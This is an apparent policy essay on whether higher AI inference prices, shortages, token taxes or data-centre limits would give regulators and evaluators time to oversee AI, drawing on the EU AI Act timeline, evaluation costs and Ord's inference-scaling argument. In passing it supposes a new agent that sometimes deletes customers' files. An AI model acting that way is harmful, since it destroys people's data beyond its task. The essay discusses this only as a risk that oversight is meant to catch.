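Tests for rare behaviour are more expensive. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $6 a run, roughly what GPT-5.5 cost on a research problem, those runs would cost $18,000. If the price doubles and the budget stays the same, the evaluator can afford only 1,500 runs, and the chance of seeing the behaviour falls to 78%. Most evaluators would also want to repeat the test for each new model and for many kinds of misbehaviour.

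Outside researchers feel such an increase before the laboratories do. They pay list prices, often from a grant fixed a year or more earlier. A laboratory can run the same test at cost, and $18,000 is less than its heaviest user can spend in a day.

Token prices fell during most of 2026, though, so outsiders who test models through an API could afford more runs. Researchers who study what happens inside a model were worse off, because they usually have to run an open-weight model on chips they own or rent. Renting eight H100s for 30 days cost about $9,800 at the October 2025 contract price and $17,000 at the market rate in late November 2026. The increase for a short rental may be smaller, since the 2025 price required a one-year contract.

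Cheaper evaluation would help less than one might expect from the number of extra checks. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) argues that a company that now checks a tenth of its transactions might check all of them if machine evaluation becomes cheap enough. But the machines tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment Hill cites, nine leading models acting as judges together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

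This also limits what a price rise would cost. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, with correlation r, then n judges are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, four judges are worth about 1.7, so an evaluator who has to drop five of the nine loses little. Human experts, new kinds of test and better access to the model would add more than extra judges of the same kind, and their cost depends much less on the price of tokens.

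Access was the main obstacle in METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. Cheaper inference would not have let readers check that evidence.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check how the computing is divided. The companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which should discourage them from using it to make models more capable. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimum based on the results.

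Reserving a minimum share of computing for safety work would stop a laboratory from cutting that work first in a shortage. But if total computing came in 10% below plan, a laboratory that kept to the minimum would also have 10% less for safety. Independent evaluators would need their own budget for chips or tokens, since the rule would cover only the laboratory's computing.

### Who keeps access

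A price rise first excludes people with little money, whatever they want to use AI for. Large buyers also get better terms. SpaceX, for example, used to charge a premium for small clusters. ITPro reports that OpenAI appears willing to pay for its researchers' heavy use, while token costs have become a recurring problem for many businesses.

Low wages make the difference larger. In the earlier example of a four-hour task, AI was cheaper than a person at $75 an hour as long as tokens cost less than $5.63 per million. If the same work pays $5 an hour, the person costs $20 and half an hour of checking costs $2.50, so the break-even price falls to 38 cents per million tokens. At $1 per million tokens, AI would still be much cheaper than a person earning $75 an hour in San Francisco, but it would cost more than a person in a country where the work pays $5 an hour.

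The cheapest models change this conclusion. With DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the tokens for one attempt cost 30 cents. If half the attempts succeeded, a usable result would cost $5.60, and Flash's price could rise 25-fold before hiring the person earning $5 an hour became cheaper. Higher prices would therefore make the best models too expensive for poorer countries long before they stopped all automation there.

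People with suitable hardware can avoid high prices by running open-weight models. Epoch AI found that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year. Someone who already owns a good graphics card then pays only for electricity, even during a chip shortage. New cards may be expensive while memory is scarce, though, and a single user gets none of the savings from batching.

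A provider can see what its customers ask for and close their accounts, but nobody supervises a person who runs an open model on a private computer. Lisk estimates that few ordinary customers switch from closed to open models when prices rise. People who plan to misuse AI have an additional reason to switch, so even a small shift could include many of the users who most need oversight.

### Whether a few large buyers are easier to supervise

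High prices could help oversight by concentrating AI in fewer hands. A regulator can inspect five companies much more easily than five million customers, and a large company has assets to lose if it breaks the rules. Plans such as reserving a minimum share of computing for safety depend on having only a few laboratories, with data centres that auditors can find.

The use of AI computing power wasn't very concentrated at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20%. If their computing power quadruples every year from a 20% share while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers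 this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue without dramatic economic change.

Research on the most capable models is already concentrated in a few companies, so a price rise wouldn't add much to regulators' ability to oversee it. Supervising these companies would cover most frontier research, where the largest risks may arise, but it would do little to stop a scammer using a cheap model.

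Large buyers are also harder to overrule. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. No regulator could arrange such access to millions of small users. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and used it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow its frontier research unless the rest of the industry does too.

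## Would slower deployment give overseers time they could use?

If efficiency triples every year, a doubling of AI prices adds about 7.6 months to the time before a given job is worth automating, and a tripling adds a year. For the newest capabilities, which get cheaper fastest, a doubling adds less than three months. How much overseers can do with the extra time depends on how long their work takes.

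### How long oversight takes

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, shows how long a law can take. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text came out in July 2024, after lawmakers had added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The last rules will apply in August 2028, about seven years after the proposal, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

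Late technical standards have delayed the AI Act. Harmonised standards spell out how to meet the Act's broad requirements, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and are still working on the rest. As of that month, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

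Because of these delays, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Standalone systems now have until December 2027, 16 months longer, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, a year longer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, also attributes the postponement to member states' lateness in setting up the authorities and procedures the law needs. The postponement itself took eight months to go from proposal to law. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

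The United Nations has a more ambitious timetable but much less to build on. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants it to cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes the call as one to "begin discussions", and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He also said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The EU, which has its own parliament and civil service, took three years to get from a proposal to a final text.

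The earlier delay formula can be turned round to give the one-off price rise that would delay AI use by a given time, k = r^t. With r = 3, the results are:

| Step | Time | Price rise for an equal delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing the EU's postponement | 8 months | 2.1-fold |
| Agreeing a UN framework, on Guterres's timetable | 12 months | 3-fold |
| The EU's extra time for standalone high-risk systems | 16 months | 4.3-fold |
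| First EU standard, from request to publication | 41 months | 43-fold |
| AI Act, from proposal to full application | about 7 years | about 2,200-fold |

Token prices fell in 2026 even though rents for Blackwell GPUs roughly tripled, so most buyers didn't face even the smallest of these price rises during that year's shortage.

Running a safety test can be much quicker than agreeing on what to test for and which result should stop a release. For example, 3,000 runs would probably catch a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and they take 30 hours if each lasts an hour and 100 run at a time. Guterres told the Security Council that countries still need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI released successors to two of its GPT-5.6 models 75 days after launching them. At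 that pace, a company would replace its models about 16 times in the 41 months that Europe took to publish one standard.

A delay can still be useful if it covers only part of the process, though. Suppose a capability would come into wide use in January 2027, and the rule for it applies from December 2027. People would lack the rule's protection for 11 months, and a delay of 7.6 months would cut that to 3.4. This works only if the rulemakers keep to their date. The EU's 16-month postponement lost more than twice as much time as a doubling of AI prices would have gained.

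### The case for an expensive start

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revision of his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives the fullest argument that costly inference would help overseers. It is about inference scaling rather than a chip shortage. Inference scaling makes a model more capable by using more computing for each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer.

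When a model's ability comes from training alone, the developer can use the chips that trained it to run many copies as soon as it is ready. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated "millions". If the same ability needs 100 times as much inference per task, those chips can do only 1% as many tasks, equivalent to running 10,000 copies instead of a million.

Each tenfold increase in inference can make the system up to ten times as expensive to use. The first systems to match people at a job might therefore cost more than the people. Ord argues that policymakers could then see the systems demonstrated, and safety researchers could study them, before the systems transformed society. A system that was much cheaper than people from the start would leave less time for this, because its developer could deploy it at once and spend the large profits on chips for more copies.

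High prices at launch would also limit the damage from early mistakes. If a new agent sometimes deletes its customers' files, it is better to discover this while only a few hundred companies can afford the agent than after a few million have installed it.

The time gained could be considerable. If a system costs 100 times as much as the person it could replace, and its cost falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, as Denain estimates, it becomes competitive after two to three years. At the same rates, a chip shortage that doubles prices adds only four to five months. Inference scaling also lengthens the oversight window by making the capability available earlier, in an expensive form, so overseers can start work sooner, whereas a shortage can only delay wide use.

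But the argument depends on the newest capabilities being expensive compared with wages, and so far the evidence for that is weak. On METR's software tasks, successful runs near a model's time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as paying a person. Ord may be right about future systems, or about jobs where a model has to try many times, but coding agents weren't expensive enough when they arrived to give officials extra time to study them.

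Ord sees several ways inference scaling makes oversight harder. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, so a high cost per task may not stop them. Several laws also use the amount of computation in a model's training to determine whether it gets extra scrutiny, and the EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations. A model trained with 10^24 would fall below it, yet with 10,000 times more inference it might perform like one trained with 10^27. Companies can also spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so governments would learn less from watching the largest data centres.

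High prices can also keep people from seeing what AI can do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that people no longer all have access to the same AI, citing an OpenAI subscription that costs ten times as much as the ordinary one. A legislator who tries a cheap model may conclude there is little to worry about. Demonstrations of more capable models would correct this, but someone would have to arrange them.

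### Stronger models arriving all at once

Developers keep improving models while customers wait for lower prices. When prices fall, companies could quickly adopt models with another year of improvements. Overseers would then face the same change in less time.

Suppose the cost of a fixed task would normally fall threefold a year, but a shortage holds it level for 12 months. Then the shortage ends, and within three months the cost falls fourfold, to where it would have been anyway. At a price elasticity of 0.8, AI use triples in those three months instead of over the full 15, and at 0.3 it rises by half. These figures exclude demand growth from other causes, such as better models, which would make the jump larger.

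A chip shortage is unlikely to end in a sudden surge of AI use, because use can grow only as fast as companies add chips and run them more efficiently. While chips are scarce, nearly all of them are in use, which leaves no reserve for a rush of new customers. Companies adopting AI also need months to connect it to their data and retrain staff. A surge is more likely if several memory factories open at about the same time, or if a new technique makes a strong model much cheaper to run.

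Ord describes one such technique, iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model reason at length, then trains a new model to give the same answers without the extra reasoning, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned this way. Two copies of its network played 25,000 games, with each copy searching through thousands of possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search found, and started again with the improved network. After 40 days the program's rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, and so with much less computing per move, the network reached 3,055, which is professional level.

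Nobody has shown publicly that this works as well for language models, and Ord lists many ways it could stall. If it does work, a company could improve its models for months before outsiders noticed, since the EU threshold triggers oversight only when a model goes on the market. In that case, Ord expects less regulatory attention and a more abrupt shock when the company deploys the model.

High prices make this path more attractive, because a laboratory can use the chips that customers no longer need for training instead. A delay caused by customers' budgets therefore gives overseers less usable time than an equally long delay that also slows development.

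### Would a price rise slow development too?

AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers and investors, so a fall in revenue could delay the development of new models as well as their deployment. Some safety advocates would welcome that. But a shortage doesn't necessarily reduce revenue. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.3, a doubling of prices cuts use by 19% and raises total spending by 62%. Chip owners and chipmakers receive much of the extra money and have a strong incentive to spend it on expansion.

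A tax can restrain the companies' growth in a way that an equally severe shortage doesn't. If a tax doubles the price and buyers respond in the same way, use again falls by 19%, but the government takes half of what buyers spend, so the sellers' revenue also falls by 19%.

In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a post for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ostertag (2026) argues that a tax on computing would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little for workers. The libertarian Reason Foundation adds, in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more productive, so a tax on all of it penalises both uses. Extra time may still help safety, but these drawbacks are serious enough that a general slowdown would have to improve safety quite a lot to be worthwhile.

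### The pressure to build

A shortage also gives governments a reason to speed up deployment, as in the US energy secretary's push for faster grid connections. Even the Barbados summit on AI safety included a proposal for regional pools of GPUs so that every country would have some computing power. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said there that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread needed to accelerate, especially in the global South. Poorer countries would probably see a long period of high prices as exclusion, even if it helped regulators elsewhere.

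The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that some executives with ties to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want AI development to slow down, but the chiefs of Nvidia and Meta don't. At a meeting that President Trump convened in September, company leaders signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

Governments could use the pressure to their advantage. A company that urgently needs a site and a power connection might accept outside audits in exchange for a faster permit. Buyers of AI have less bargaining power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that the ability to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of sale. A provider with spare capacity might agree to that, but one with more customers than it can serve can sell to someone else.

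### Planning for an unknown end

A regulator can't easily hire inspectors for two years based on a GPU price index, because prices can fall quickly. In November 2026, after months of steep increases, B200 rents fell almost a tenth from their peak in about two weeks. In August, nobody could have told a standards committee how long any slowdown in deployment would last.

When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, the Commission first proposed to make the new dates depend on when the necessary standards and guidance were ready. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. A fixed date can turn out to be wrong, but companies and authorities know when they have to be ready.

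Still, an unpredictable delay helps work that is already under way. A committee already working on a test gets more done before the capability spreads, whether or not it knew about the delay in advance. But it can't start a two-year project because of a delay it didn't foresee.

### Token taxes

A government that wanted a longer delay could raise the price of inference by taxing it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents when a customer buys $1 of tokens. The tax would apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, and only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

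Irwin and colleagues propose a tax to replace revenue that governments may lose when AI does work that people now do. The tax depends on where the customer is, not where the model runs, so that countries without their own AI companies also share in the proceeds. It isn't meant to slow AI down, and its exemption for business use would keep that effect small. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Companies that run coding agents to build their products are intermediate users in the usual sense, so the tax would miss most of the automation that worries people.

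The exemption has a sound economic reason. Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, on which Irwin and colleagues draw, distinguishes between taxing AI services when people consume them and taxing the chips and data centres behind them. Taxing the equipment discourages companies from investing in it, which would appeal to someone who wants to slow AI.

Irwin and colleagues also answer an objection based on the Jevons effect, that a tax would keep prices up and so prevent some of the wide benefits that AI brings as it gets cheaper and spreads through the economy. They reply that governments could wait to collect the tax until AI is causing transformative growth, and that the economic risks outweigh the benefit of lower prices in any case. Waiting makes sense if the tax is meant to raise revenue, but it defeats the purpose if the tax is meant to help oversight, because AI will already be in wide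 use by the time it is transforming growth.

### How high would the tax have to be?

Suppose the constant-capability price is $1 and falls 70% a year without a tax, close to the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter. After t years, the tax rate needed to hold the price at $1 is

tax rate = (1 ÷ 0.3)^t − 1

After one year the untaxed price is 30 cents, so the tax has to add 70 cents, or 233% of that price, to bring the total to $1. The last column shows what buyers would pay if the government instead charged a fixed tax of 50 cents.

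| Time | Untaxed price | Tax needed to hold it at $1 | Price with a fixed 50-cent tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $1.00 | 0% | $1.50 |
| 6 months | 55 cents | 83% | $1.05 |
| 1 year | 30 cents | 233% | 80 cents |
| 2 years | 9 cents | about 1,010% | 59 cents |
| 3 years | 2.7 cents | about 3,600% | 53 cents |

Real proposals have much lower rates. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in the US House of Representatives that would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10%. If prices fall 70% a year, a 2% tax means buyers get each lower price six days later, and a 10% tax means they get it 29 days later.

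A tax at a constant percentage causes only a one-time delay, because prices then fall as fast as before. A fixed tax per token slows deployment more effectively because the price can't fall below the tax. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists this as an objection, since a fixed tax becomes confiscatory as prices drop. In the example, the tax is more than five times the untaxed price after two years.

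A fixed tax per token would also hit the wrong models, because it would raise the price of cheap, routine work by a much larger percentage than the price of the most capable models. At 50 cents per million tokens, input to GPT-6 Luna would cost six times as much ($0.60 instead of $0.10), while output from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost only 2.5% more. A tax on arithmetic operations would take more from large models, but a company could halve its tax on each answer by halving the computation behind it. Irwin and colleagues consider this a drawback.

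All these figures assume that sellers can pass the whole tax on to customers. They couldn't during a chip shortage, so the effects of a tax and a shortage can't simply be added together. In a shortage, prices are already high enough to match demand to the chips available. If a tax pushed them higher, some chips would stand idle, and their owners would cut rents to win back customers, which they could do because running costs are only a small part of the rent. Customers would then pay about the same as before, and the tax would come out of the chip owners' profits. Deployment would slow only once lower rents had discouraged companies from buying new chips, or if laboratories moved chips to their own research, where a tax on sales wouldn't apply.

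### Avoiding the tax

With a 233% tax, a company saves money by running an open-weight model itself as long as this costs less than 3.3 times the untaxed commercial price. Ordinary price changes move few customers from closed to open models, but this increase would be far outside the range that Lisk studied. Irwin and colleagues treat self-hosting as an unsolved problem. They suggest research into an international register of advanced GPUs and into hardware that can prove what a chip has been doing, but neither would detect someone running a model on a good gaming card.

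Customers could also buy from foreign providers. The tax would still apply, because it depends on where the customer is, but a government has little power to collect it from a provider with no staff or property in the country. If many countries tax tokens, the United States may also retaliate. Irwin and colleagues point out that it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies. They think a group of countries acting together, such as the EU, could resist such pressure better than a single country.

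Even honest companies would have trouble defining a token. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count varies between languages. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify one token. If OpenAI switches to charging business customers for completed work, as its finance chief would like, their bills may not list tokens. The House bill's alternative charge on revenue would cover that case.

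Irwin and colleagues propose that computing providers check the token counts. Standard rates for each type of model would replace counts that can't be trusted. If both methods fail, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers haven't yet worked out how to do either of the first two, so for now every audit would need that access.

### Limiting data centres instead

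A government could also restrict how much computing companies install and let the market set the price. The choice between a tax and a limit matters because nobody knows how strongly buyers respond to price. A tax that doubles the price could cut use by anywhere from 19%, at an elasticity of 0.3, to 53%, at 1.1. A limit that cuts use by 30% would raise the price 3.3-fold at the lower elasticity and 1.4-fold at the higher. If the purpose is to give overseers time, the limit is the better fit, because the government would know how much it slows use, even though it wouldn't know the price.

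But AI use can keep growing under a limit on data centres. If efficiency triples every year, the same chips can do three times as much work a year later, so AI use could triple annually even under a total freeze on new sites. Owners could also replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings. To keep the amount of work level, they would have to switch off two thirds of their chips every year, which no moratorium has required.

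Unlike a token tax, a limit would also affect training and research. This could be an advantage, since delaying new capabilities helps overseers more than slowing the spread of old ones. But when chips ran short in 2026, laboratories seem to have protected research and let customers wait, and they might do so again under a limit. Companies would find a ban on very large sites harder to work around for training than for inference because, as Ord notes, they gain from training a model in one place but can run it almost anywhere.

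Under a limit, high prices enrich whoever already owns data centres, whereas a tax brings the money to the government, which could spend some of it on inspectors. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes and fees on data centres and two on chips. A tax on data centres' electricity would hardly slow deployment, since doubling the price of power adds only a few per cent to the cost of a chip-hour. Ramzanali also points out that US tax rules currently favour building data centres. Many states exempt them from sales tax, for example. Ending such exemptions would be an easier first step than a 233% tax, though a much smaller one.

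### What has to be ready

Extra months help most when a rule exists and most of what is needed to apply it is in place. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, for example, are already law, and the remaining work is mainly to finish standards that committees are already writing and to set up national authorities that member states are already supposed to have. If AI spread more slowly in 2027, fewer high-risk systems would be in use before the rules applied. For general-purpose models, the extra time would produce no standards until the Commission requested them.

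Time doesn't improve a bad rule by itself, either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the changes of 2026 were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". One can accept this point without sharing her view of the Act, because lawmakers had an unusual opportunity to reconsider the rules and mainly moved the dates.

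Methods for overseeing inference are less advanced than the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the governance of computing still deals mostly with training. Engineers have proposed ways to verify what a chip is running and to control agents while they work, but they haven't said who would be responsible for using them, and policy writers have proposed obligations without specifying a mechanism to enforce them. The paper sorts the mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. Somebody still has to build the missing ones, and a few months is a short time to do that.

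Overseers also need access to the models and the authority to act on what they find. OpenAI had both in the summer of 2026, when it restricted work on Astra and paused some of its training for two weeks. The two weeks were useful because the people who saw the problem could also stop the work. An outside evaluator without access to the model could have done less, even with ten months.

Overseers could finish some useful work in the time that a price rise might realistically give them. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel on AI notes in a brief that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and recommends that countries test them in their own languages. A health ministry with a few trained staff and access to the model could do that for one medical chatbot within months, without waiting for a treaty.
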